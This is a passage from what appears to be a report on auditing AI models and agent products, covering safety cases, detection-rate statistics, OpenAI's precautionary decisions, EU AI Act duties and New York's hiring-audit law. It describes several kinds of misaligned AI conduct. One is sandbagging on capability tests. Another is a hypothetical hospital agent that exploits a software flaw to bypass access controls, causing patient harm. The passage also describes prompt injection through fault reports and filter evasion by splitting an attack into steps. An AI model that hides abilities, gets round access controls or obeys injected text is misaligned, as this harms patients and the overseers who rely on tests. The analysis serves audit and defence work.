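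The template leaves three claims without evidence. The first, that every attack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The second, that proxy tasks are adequate if the tasks and passing scores are well chosen, is plausible but unproven. The third, that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a test to miss an ability, is doubtful. A dishonest developer could train its model to fail, and the failure would then come from neither a lack of effort by the testers nor the model's own strategy.

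### A short case for Developer A

Developer A could use the same method to defend a narrower claim than the one it wants to publish. Suppose it claims that, for the next six months, an API user with ordinary IT skills, no security training and a computing budget of up to $500 cannot complete a multi-step attack on a hospital network. The table sets out the steps of this invented case.

| Step | Claim | Support | Status |
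|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test covers the ways in which such a person would attack a hospital | A list of threats, reviewed by outside experts | Assumption: the experts overlooked nothing important |
| 2 | A model that fails on the practice networks would fail on a real one | Hospital security staff compare the networks with their own | Assumption: nobody can test it on a working hospital |
| 3 | The model completed no attack in 200 runs | Full logs, checked by a second team | Evidence |
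| 4 | 200 failures are enough to judge what $500 can buy | The statistical limit on the success rate | Not supported |
| 5 | The auditors got at least as much out of the model as this person could | Several prompts, security tools, further training | Assumption, with good evidence for an unskilled attacker |
| 6 | The model was trying to succeed | Training on correct demonstrations; runs with fewer clues that it was a test | Assumption, partly tested |
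| 7 | The person has only API access to the version that the auditors tested | A version check and a review of how Developer A protects the weights | Evidence for the version; assumption that nobody steals the weights |
| 8 | Nothing will change the answer within six months | Monitoring for new tools and methods, and a duty to revise the case | Assumption about the future |

Only step 3 rests on evidence alone. Step 4 fails because $500 buys about 50 attempts at AISI's average cost. Even if all 200 runs were independent, the results would be consistent with a success rate of 1.5%, which would give the attacker a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Developer A has to build more networks and run more tests, or make a smaller claim. The main reason to write a safety case is to expose gaps like this one between an impressive number of failures and the claim it is supposed to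 support.

### What a failure does to the odds

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. For the result as a whole, auditors can do this with Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. If a model without the ability never passes, the probability that a model has the ability despite failing is

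p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 500 of 1,000 models have a hazardous capability, a test with a 70% detection rate catches 350 of them and misses 150. The 500 models without the capability also test negative, so 150 of the 650 negative results, or 23%, come from models that have it. With a 95% detection rate, the test misses only 25 models that have the capability, or about 5% of 525 negative results.

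| Probability before the test | Detection rate 30% | Detection rate 70% | Detection rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 55% | 17% |

The detection rate depends on luck in the test runs, and also on whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether the elicitation was good enough and whether the model was trying. The 95% confidence that statisticians attach to a series of failed runs covers only luck on these particular tasks, and auditors can raise it by repeating the test. If the auditors think each of the other three conditions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the detection rate can't be higher than 73%. At that rate, a model that was as likely as not to have the ability before testing still has about a one-in-five chance of having it after failing every run.

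Auditors can't infer the detection rate from the failed runs, because a model fails whether it lacks the ability or the test misses it. They can estimate the rate by testing other models that have already completed comparable attacks elsewhere, using the same practice networks, tools and budget. If those models fail too, the test is too weak. If ten such models all succeed, the auditors can be 95% confident that the detection rate for models of this kind is at least 74%. To show a rate of at least 95%, they would need 59 distinct capable models to all succeed, and there are nowhere near that many. A figure such as 95% will therefore usually be a judgement, and auditors should label it as one.

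A second test helps if it can find what the first missed. Suppose another team uses different networks and tools, has the same 70% detection rate, and its misses are unrelated to the first team's. If it also finds nothing, the 23% would fall to about 8%. If both teams use the same tools and miss the same things, the figure would stay close to 23%.

The starting probability also matters, and it tends to rise. If competitors' models of similar general ability already complete such attacks, 80% may be a fairer starting point for Developer A than 50%. If the model then failed a test with a 70% detection rate, it would still be more likely than not to have the ability.

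### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that capability tests can set an upper bound at all. In their view more thorough testing can't overcome the problem, because testers only ever observe behaviour. They give four reasons:

- Elicitation. There is no principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's best performance. Their main example is the jump from 5% to 100% with Google's Naptime system.
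- Learning in context. Even a model that narrowly fails every component of an attack may pick up the missing skills while it works.
- Unforeseen threats. Testers can't look for dangers they haven't thought of, and a model that learns new skills by itself has no fixed set of abilities to list.
- Missing precursors. Developers hope to see easier abilities appear before dangerous ones and take them as a warning. But a model could gain both between two scheduled tests, one cause could produce both at once, or a breakthrough could skip the expected order.

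Barnett and Thiergart concede that a test for misuse could in principle be adequate if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, since a criminal can use only the abilities that people manage to draw out. Evaluators can have real advantages, such as a version without refusal training and permission to train the model further. These advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations don't meet the condition anyway. They make no such concession about a model that acts by itself, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

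### Margins, precursors and narrower claims

One reply is to leave a margin by setting thresholds low enough that some improvement after release wouldn't make the model dangerous, as Goemans and colleagues recommend. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements to prompts and software, and for further training with about a tenth of the compute used in pre-training. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case.

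A margin protects against gradual improvement, but the jump from 5% to 100% would have exceeded any margin measured in percentage points. Measuring the margin by task difficulty is safer. Developer A could withdraw its claim of inability as soon as the model moves from one machine to a second, long before it completes an attack. If the model can't move between machines even with months of expert help, it is less likely to suddenly become able to complete an attack, though nobody can say how much less likely.

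Another reply is to test for precursors. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistent operation. It chose a test for each skill, and treats a model as below the "High" threshold unless it passes all three.

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to precursors applies mainly to forecasts about future models. For a finished model, the question is whether the attack is possible without the precursor, not the order in which abilities appear. A model that can't enter the first machine can't go on to the second, so failure on a necessary step is strong evidence that it can't carry out the attack. But weak elicitation can hide an easy skill as well as a hard one, and a skill that past attackers needed may not be necessary for a model. For example, a criminal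 who can run thousands of copies of a model at once may not need each one to be consistent.

The most persuasive reply is to limit the claim to a named attacker, budget and period, as Developer A's short case does. This builds on Barnett and Thiergart's concession. An amateur with API access has no helpful-only version, can't retrain the model freely and probably knows less than the auditors about drawing out its abilities. But the limits have to match the actual threat. A claim about amateurs doesn't cover a government that steals the weights, or Deployer B's agent if the danger is that the agent itself acts harmfully.

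Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right about the sentence Developer A wants to publish, because "cannot" sets no limits on attacker, budget or time. They go too far if they mean that failed tests are always weak evidence. If a test with a high detection rate for a weak attacker finds nothing, such an attacker is less likely to be able to elicit the capability, and a decision about an API product may need no more than that. For thefts by well-funded attackers and for models that act on their own, none of the replies provides an upper bound, so the developer needs an argument based on safeguards.

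A finding that a capability is absent can quickly become outdated as new models are released. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High in cybersecurity, but predicted that models would do so in the near future. Less than three months later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three precursor tests. The earlier judgement may have been correct for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it would soon have been wrong if applied to the models that followed.

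### Objections from safety engineers

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some of them think AI researchers have borrowed the name without the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects mainly that AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and a successful test flight is only one part of the argument. An inability argument, by comparison, is that a model is safe because testers didn't find a problem.

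They also criticise the template directly, noting that Goemans and colleagues give three pieces of evidence for the claim about novel cyberattacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The criticism is fair, because having a monitoring system means a developer might notice a new kind of attack, but doesn't show that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one. Goemans and colleagues list ways this inference could fail among the template's defeaters, but don't answer them there.

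Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Developer A's safety case could easily become such an exercise if the developer filled in the eight steps after announcing a release date. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

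Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for release decisions and said that earlier decisions matter too, so part of the objection concerns a limit they chose openly. Feakins and colleagues offer only a basic example of their alternative and accept that many quantitative methods from their field may not work on language models. Still, the advice from Feakins and colleagues would improve an inability argument. If Developer A had removed material about network attacks from its training data and documented this, the auditors would have a reason to expect inability before they ran any test. They could then start the calculation above from a lower probability, though they would have to start from a higher one if the developer had trained its model on thousands of hacking exercises.

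### Acting as if the ability were present

When a developer can't show that a capability is absent, it can apply the safeguards it would need if the capability were present. OpenAI has done this repeatedly under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks. If a model reaches the policy's High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

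| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 17, 2025 | February 5, 2026 | August 7 and September 1, 2026 |
| Threshold | High in biology and chemistry: meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | High in cybersecurity: removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Critical in cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
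| Finding | No definitive evidence, treated as High | Cannot rule out High, treated as High | Cannot rule out Critical in August; meets Critical in September |
| Main reason | Small gains over models that were already close | First to pass all three precursor tests | Internal tests and expert assessments, later confirmed by working attacks |

The evidence on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and uses software, was mixed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while its predecessor o3 had averaged 1.5. But seven invited experts found that it still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together move a model past the threshold for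 hazardous capability. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure of the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised this precaution in *Risky Business*. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for a GPT-5 model soon afterwards.

OpenAI had a clearer trigger for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests include no defenders and cover only some kinds of flaw. The model only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional capture-the-flag puzzles, and scored 90% against 87% on known flaws in web applications. OpenAI had judged that the older model lacked the necessary consistency, so a small difference decided which safeguards applied.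 Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the model "hits 'high'", but the card says only that OpenAI couldn't rule this out.

The system card also reports that OpenAI counts refusals on biology tests as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. This may overstate what the model can do, but it prevents a developer from mistaking a refusal for inability.

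Later evidence confirmed that OpenAI was right to take precautions with Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By September 1, experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from this that Astra meets the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have kept developing a Critical model for over three weeks without the required safeguards.

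OpenAI placed the burden of proof differently in each case. With ChatGPT agent, it accepted that it had to show the model was not dangerous, and applied safeguards because it couldn't. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it accepted this burden only after the model had passed all three precursor tests. A model that failed any of them counted as below High, and anyone who suspected otherwise had to prove it. This arrangement is reasonable only if the tests have a high detection rate. With Astra, OpenAI took on the burden after preliminary results, and by September it had proof that the ability was present.

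Once a developer accepts that an ability may be present, it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said it believed its safeguards for Astra were sufficient. Outsiders often can't check such statements. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the 2025 release, calls a claim to have put High-level security controls in place "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". OpenAI also judged its own evidence in all three cases, so it accepted the burden of proof without having to convince anyone independent.

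### False alarms and misses

Precautions against an ability that the model lacks can still delay development, use computing power and interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a longer delay to its largest planned training run, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI was responding to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to concerns about Astra's abilities. It warns that its safeguards may also stop users' legitimate work, including some that has no obvious connection with security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops. For Deployer B, whose agent routinely scans networks and resets accounts, a false alarm could leave a hospital server broken overnight.

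A miss means that a dangerous model is released without the safeguards it needs. Let q be the probability that the ability is present despite the failed test, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the net loss from leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model. Precaution has the lower expected cost when

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are justified when the probability that the capability is present exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In the earlier example, a test with a detection rate of 95% leaves exactly this probability, so adding safeguards and omitting them are equally good choices. A test with a detection rate of 70% leaves a probability of 23%, which is well above the threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, as it might be for a biological weapon, and the odds were even before the test, the detection rate would have to reach 99.9% before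 the developer could omit safeguards. No current test can be shown to detect the capability that reliably. It can therefore be sensible to add safeguards without definitive evidence, even when the capability is probably absent.

When an audit misses a hazardous capability, most of the harm falls on strangers, whereas the developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm. A developer that considers only the harm to itself will therefore demand too much proof of danger. Auditors can counter this by asking the developer to state, before the test, what probability of a miss it will accept and on whose behalf.

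### What an auditor can sign

The table shows how Developer A's auditors might word their conclusions. The results are invented.

| Wording they can defend | Wording the evidence doesn't support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model completed no attack in 200 runs on ten practice networks, under the conditions listed." | "The model cannot carry out a network attack." | The result doesn't cover other tools, networks or budgets |
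| "It completed single steps on four networks, so it may help someone who can do the rest." | "The model gives attackers no useful help." | The main score counted only complete attacks |
| "We judge that this test would have found the ability about 70% of the time." | "We are 95% certain that the model lacks the ability." | The 95% in the statistical limit concerns luck in the runs |
| "We did not test what a well-funded group could do with the weights." | "No attacker could get further than we did." | Other attackers may have better data, more money or deeper access |
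| "We found no proof that the model has reached the threshold, and we cannot rule it out." | "The model is below the threshold." | A missing success is weaker evidence than a demonstrated inability |

Auditors can truthfully write "We found no evidence that the model can attack a network" whether the model failed 200 times or was never tested. They should therefore use the statement only alongside a description of how hard they looked. In September 2026, OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests in its system card for Astra, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

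The statement also needs an expiry date and a list of events that would invalidate it sooner. For Developer A, these events would include a new version of the model, a leak of the weights, publication of a method that draws much stronger capabilities out of similar models, and a deployer giving the model tools or permissions the auditors never tried.

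## Auditing the application and dividing duties between developer and deployer

Developer A's auditors signed a statement about a model tested on ten practice networks. But hospitals buy Deployer B's agent, which combines the model with instructions, filters, tools and passwords, and someone has to audit that combination.

This application audit, the third layer of the blueprint, has two parts. In a functionality audit, auditors check the product against its purpose. In an impact audit, they examine only how the product affects people and the environment, regardless of its purpose or design. A product can pass the first audit and fail the second, for example if an agent resets accounts exactly as intended but locks a surgeon out during an operation.

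### From purpose to monitoring

Auditors start with the purpose because, as Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar point out, an unlawful product should stay off the market however well it performs. Deployer B's purpose, routine network maintenance, is lawful. The auditors compare this purpose with the agent's permissions and with Deployer B's advertising. An agent that resets passwords doesn't need to read patient records. If Deployer B also advertises that the agent keeps intruders out, it is selling a security product, and the auditors have to test whether the agent works as one.

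The auditors then compare the product with the model's documented limits. They can list everything the agent relies on the model to do, such as telling a genuine instruction from a fake one, and look up each item in Developer A's audit report. The report may show that the model does the task well or badly, or it may include no test of that task. The auditors should list the untested items, because a reader who finds no warning tends to assume there is no problem.

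Next, auditors test the assembled product on a copy of a hospital network, with the same instructions, filters and permissions customers will get. Besides ordinary jobs, the tests should include an update that fails halfway, a locked account whose owner nobody can reach, and a fault report in which an outsider has hidden an instruction. Auditors should judge the agent by its command logs instead of its account of what it did.

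The effects are harder to estimate. Suppose 40 hospitals use the agent and it takes 500 actions a day in each. If one action in 10,000 does serious damage, the agent will cause two accidents a day on average. By the rule of three, auditors would need about 30,000 independent actions without an accident to show that the rate is no higher. The agent would take that many in one hospital in 60 days. Deployer B could therefore begin with a single hospital, have staff approve every action that might interrupt care, and count the ones they refuse.

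Some harm is too indirect to appear in such a count. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar note that researchers have struggled to establish whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause polarisation. In a hospital, slow log-ins might delay test results without anyone connecting the delay to the agent. If Deployer B introduces the agent in a few hospitals at a time, auditors can compare those hospitals with the ones still waiting for it.

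Monitoring continues after release. Deployer B has to decide in advance which events to record, how many of them will stop the agent, and who can stop it outside working hours. Software can catch a forbidden command within seconds, but people still need to read a sample of the logs because the software detects only what someone programmed it to detect. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the checks to the speed of change, with continuous automated monitoring for settings and API behaviour, a review after each new release or serious incident, and periodic in-depth assessments of matters that change more slowly, such as safety culture.

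### What the two companies have to tell each other

| Developer A sends | Deployer B sends back |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and notice before it changes | The agent's tools, passwords and permissions |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | The agent's purpose and the kinds of customer that use it |
| Test results, with the tools, budgets and safeguards behind them, and a list of what nobody tested | Results of product tests that contradict the model report |
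| Known failures, including those without a fix | Incidents and near misses, with command logs from which it has removed patient data |
| Which safeguards run on its own servers and which ones Deployer B has to build | Changes to filters and instructions, and any further training |

Developer A may not want customers to know how its model fails, and Deployer B may worry about losing its licence if it reports misuse. Their contract should therefore set deadlines for reporting incidents, such as 24 hours for a serious one, and let each side's auditors see the original records.

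Hiring software shows what happens without such a contract. Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's audit law, that most employers lease their hiring tools. Employers and their auditors usually cannot examine the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The law makes the employer responsible for an audit even though the vendor has much of the evidence.

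### Why a sound model audit may not carry over

Deployer B's agent will keep changing. In March Deployer B might add a network scanner, in April it might drop a confirmation step that annoyed hospital staff, and in May Developer A might replace the model with a newer version. Each change looks minor, but by June the agent differs from the one the auditors tested, a problem called configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

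Even if each change is probably harmless, the risk accumulates. Suppose each change has a 98% chance of leaving the audit's conclusion intact, independently of the others. After 12 changes, the chance that the conclusion still holds is 0.98¹², or about 78%. An auditor who approved each change separately would have seen only a small risk each time and missed the roughly one-in-five chance that the conclusion no longer holds.

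Abilities that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. The hospital agent has to read fault reports, some of which come from outside the hospital. It needs administrator passwords to make repairs, and it emails suppliers when a part fails. With all three abilities in place, a stranger could write a fault report that tricks the agent into emailing him the passwords. Testers who examined the abilities one at a time would miss this.

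Filters can fail in a similar way. Developer A's filter may block a user who asks for a complete network attack, but Deployer B's software divides every job into small steps and sends them to the model separately. A request to list the machines on a network looks harmless, and so does a request to check which of them lack updates. The filter works as it did in the audit, but it can miss the attack because it checks each step separately.

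Deployer B can detect drift by keeping an exact record of the audited configuration, including the model version, instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and having software compare it with the live agent every day. This keeps the company aware of the changes it has made, but doesn't show whether they are dangerous.

### When to audit again

The company that makes a change should order and pay for the new audit, because it knows about the change first. But it has a reason to call the change trivial, so the contract should give the other company and the hospitals the right to demand an audit when they have evidence of a problem.

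| Change | What to test again | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A retrains or replaces the model | The model's hazardous capabilities, then the agent with the new version | Developer A, then Deployer B |
| Deployer B trains the model further | Hazardous capabilities, refusals and the agent as a whole | Deployer B, with access from Developer A |
| The agent gets a new tool, password or permission | The agent as a whole; network attacks too, if Developer A's tests lacked a comparable tool | Deployer B |
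| Someone loosens a filter, an approval step or an instruction | The remaining safeguards | The company that loosened it |
| Deployer B sells the agent to a new kind of customer, such as a power company | Purpose and effects | Deployer B |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | Whatever the earlier audit should have caught | Deployer B, or Developer A if several products are affected |
| The weights leak, or someone publishes a much better elicitation method | The model's hazardous capabilities | Developer A |
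| Six months pass without any of these | A sample of the original tests | Deployer B |

A hospital shouldn't need three weeks of auditing to correct a spelling mistake in the instructions. For small changes, Deployer B can run a fixed set of automated tests and call in the auditors only if the results shift. The last row covers small changes that each pass these tests but add up over time. Agents that act without supervision may need a stricter schedule, since Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar expect any fixed procedure to become obsolete as systems grow more autonomous.

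### Who is who under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider is one whose system includes an AI model, often from another company. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. Despite its name, Deployer B is legally the agent's provider because it sells the agent under its own brand. The hospital is the deployer.

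| Legal role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer A | Keep technical documentation, and inform the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. If the model poses "systemic risk", also evaluate it, attack it in tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Downstream provider | Deployer B | If the agent is high-risk: manage risks, test the agent, document it, assess its conformity before sale and monitor it afterwards |
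| Deployer | The hospital | If the agent is high-risk: follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs, suspend it when it appears dangerous and inform the provider of serious incidents |

If a deployer, such as a hospital, puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the deployer takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider generally still has to cooperate and supply information.

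A different rule applies to models. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Deployer B's further training would probably use far less than one thousandth of that computing power, so Developer A would remain the only model provider. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has changed. In the auditing game, training one model on a single correct example restored the abilities it had been hiding. Auditors should therefore retest the model after far smaller changes than the one-third rule covers.

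Most of Deployer B's duties depend on whether its agent counts as high-risk. The Act's list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A hospital's computer network doesn't clearly belong on that list. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the term "safety component" further. A system now qualifies if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience don't qualify.

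Deployer B could therefore describe its agent as a tool for automating routine maintenance and conclude that the high-risk rules don't apply. The agent's mistakes would be just as dangerous even if that description were honest. If the agent did count as high-risk, Deployer B could still usually do the conformity assessment itself, because the Act requires an outside body for only some systems. Hospitals that want an independent application audit should write it into the contract.

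The Omnibus divides responsibility more clearly for one kind of harm. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. If lawmakers applied the same principle to network attacks, Developer A would have to guard against foreseeable misuse by strangers, while Deployer B would be responsible only for attacks it intended. That would work for criminals' deliberate misuse of a model, but it would not cover an agent that causes harm its deployer didn't intend.

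The amendments also help auditors who look for discrimination. To compare how a product treats different groups, auditors need to know who belongs to which group, but EU law restricts the use of such data. Until now, the Act allowed an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers and to other systems and models, provided that the processing is strictly necessary and the same safeguards apply.

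### Evaluations under the Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that sign the chapter agree to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, such as agent tasks, red teaming and trials with human participants, and also test it without a fixed target in order to find unexpected abilities
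- put enough effort into elicitation to match the people who might misuse the model, and guard against sandbagging
- give their evaluators enough time, computing power and access, including to versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably similar to one already found safe or the company can't find anyone qualified
- update their report to the EU's AI Office when the grounds for accepting a risk have weakened, for instance because the model has received further training or new tools

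This is close to what a good model audit requires, but the Code binds only model providers that sign it. Developer A would have to consider new tools when it adds them to its model, while Deployer B could give its agent the same tools without any duty under the Code. Although Developer A can monitor how customers use its model, it may learn of the new tools only if Deployer B reports them.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

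The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
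| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into other products |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities had not yet set up the bodies that assess conformity. The missing standards are a reasonable excuse, since companies can't follow them until they exist, but the delay means hospitals will use agents like Deployer B's for more than a year before the duties apply, if they ever do. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July. The transparency duties, however, went ahead on schedule, according to the law firm COBALT, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that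 the AI Office has gained a larger role in enforcement.

### When New York let employers decide

New York City offers the best evidence of what happens when deployers decide for themselves whether an audit duty applies. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish the results and notify applicants. The duty applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. A tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

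In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the results. After an hour of training, each student searched employers' websites and job pages as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, they found 18 that had published audit reports and 13 that had published notices to applicants, including 11 that had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. They might not have used such a tool, might have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, or might have hidden the report deep in their website. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

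The published results were also suspiciously good. Bias auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. By convention, American regulators investigate ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Although the city's law set no minimum ratio, employers had a motive to withhold low ones, which could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

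Published audits remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit they could find and had collected 44 reports by November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller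 was told to complain to the employer in question.

Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit and so had accepted that the law applied to them. Nobody examined the much larger number that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the department could have done so but rarely did.

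According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a procedure for finding violations that no one has reported. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations, but a department that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence. Its approach may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

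The EU could have the same problem as New York, because it also lets Deployer B describe its own product. A company that decides it is exempt should at least have to register that decision and its reasons, so that a regulator can check a sample. A rule like this in New York would have let the city tell exempt employers from negligent ones without sending out 155 students to check.

### Three versions of one accident

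Suppose Deployer B trains the model further on 5,000 records of past repairs, and gives the agent a network scanner and a tool for running commands on other machines. The agent tries to repair a server but finds the account locked. It exploits a software flaw to gain administrator rights, moves to the machine that holds patient records and restarts it. Three hospitals lose access to their records for six hours, and a patient receives a drug she is allergic to.

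The model's tendency to get round access controls that block a repair caused the accident. Who should have prevented it depends on what the developer and the deployer each knew about this tendency.

| | Developer A's records | Deployer B's records |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed limit | The model got round access controls in 6 of 100 internal tests; the report to customers omits this | Its auditors asked about access controls and received no warning; they saw no problem in 20 tests of their own |
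| Ignored limit | The report describes the six cases and advises human approval for commands on other machines | Its auditors repeated the advice; a manager removed the approval step to speed up repairs |
| Limit nobody tested for | The report states that the testers gave the model no way to run commands on other machines | The company added such a tool, trained the model further and tested only whether repairs succeeded |

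In the first version, Developer A has to explain why it left out a finding that its customers needed. A governance audit should reveal who made that decision. Deployer B behaved more responsibly, but its 20 tests were weak evidence. If its agent had the same 6% rate, it would pass 20 independent tests without an incident 29% of the time. Deployer B might have run more tests if it had known what to look for.

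In the second version, Deployer B is mainly responsible, and its records show which manager took the risk. Developer A could still share responsibility. If it had received Deployer B's logs, and they had shown for weeks that nobody was approving commands, Developer A should have warned Deployer B or cut off its access.

The third version is the hardest to judge, because both companies can truthfully say they didn't know. Deployer B bears more responsibility, since it made the changes and had learned from Developer A's report what the tests left out. But if Developer A sells further training as a service and knows that many customers build agents with such tools, it should have tested at least one typical combination. If the records of Deployer B's auditors listed the new tool as untested and the company released the agent anyway, it took a known risk. If the auditors never mentioned the tool,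 they did their job badly.

In all three versions, Developer A also has to reconsider its claim that the model can't complete a multi-step network attack. The agent took most of the steps in such an attack, but it had Deployer B's tools and training, so the original model may still lack the ability. Developer A should suspend the claim until its auditors have tested the original model with the same tools.

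### Accountability and legal liability

A company is accountable if it has to explain what it did and correct what went wrong. It is liable if the law makes it pay compensation or a penalty. Audit records can largely settle who is accountable, but liability also depends on the contract, the country, the type of harm and what the injured person can prove. A company may therefore be liable for a fault recorded in its audit as someone else's.

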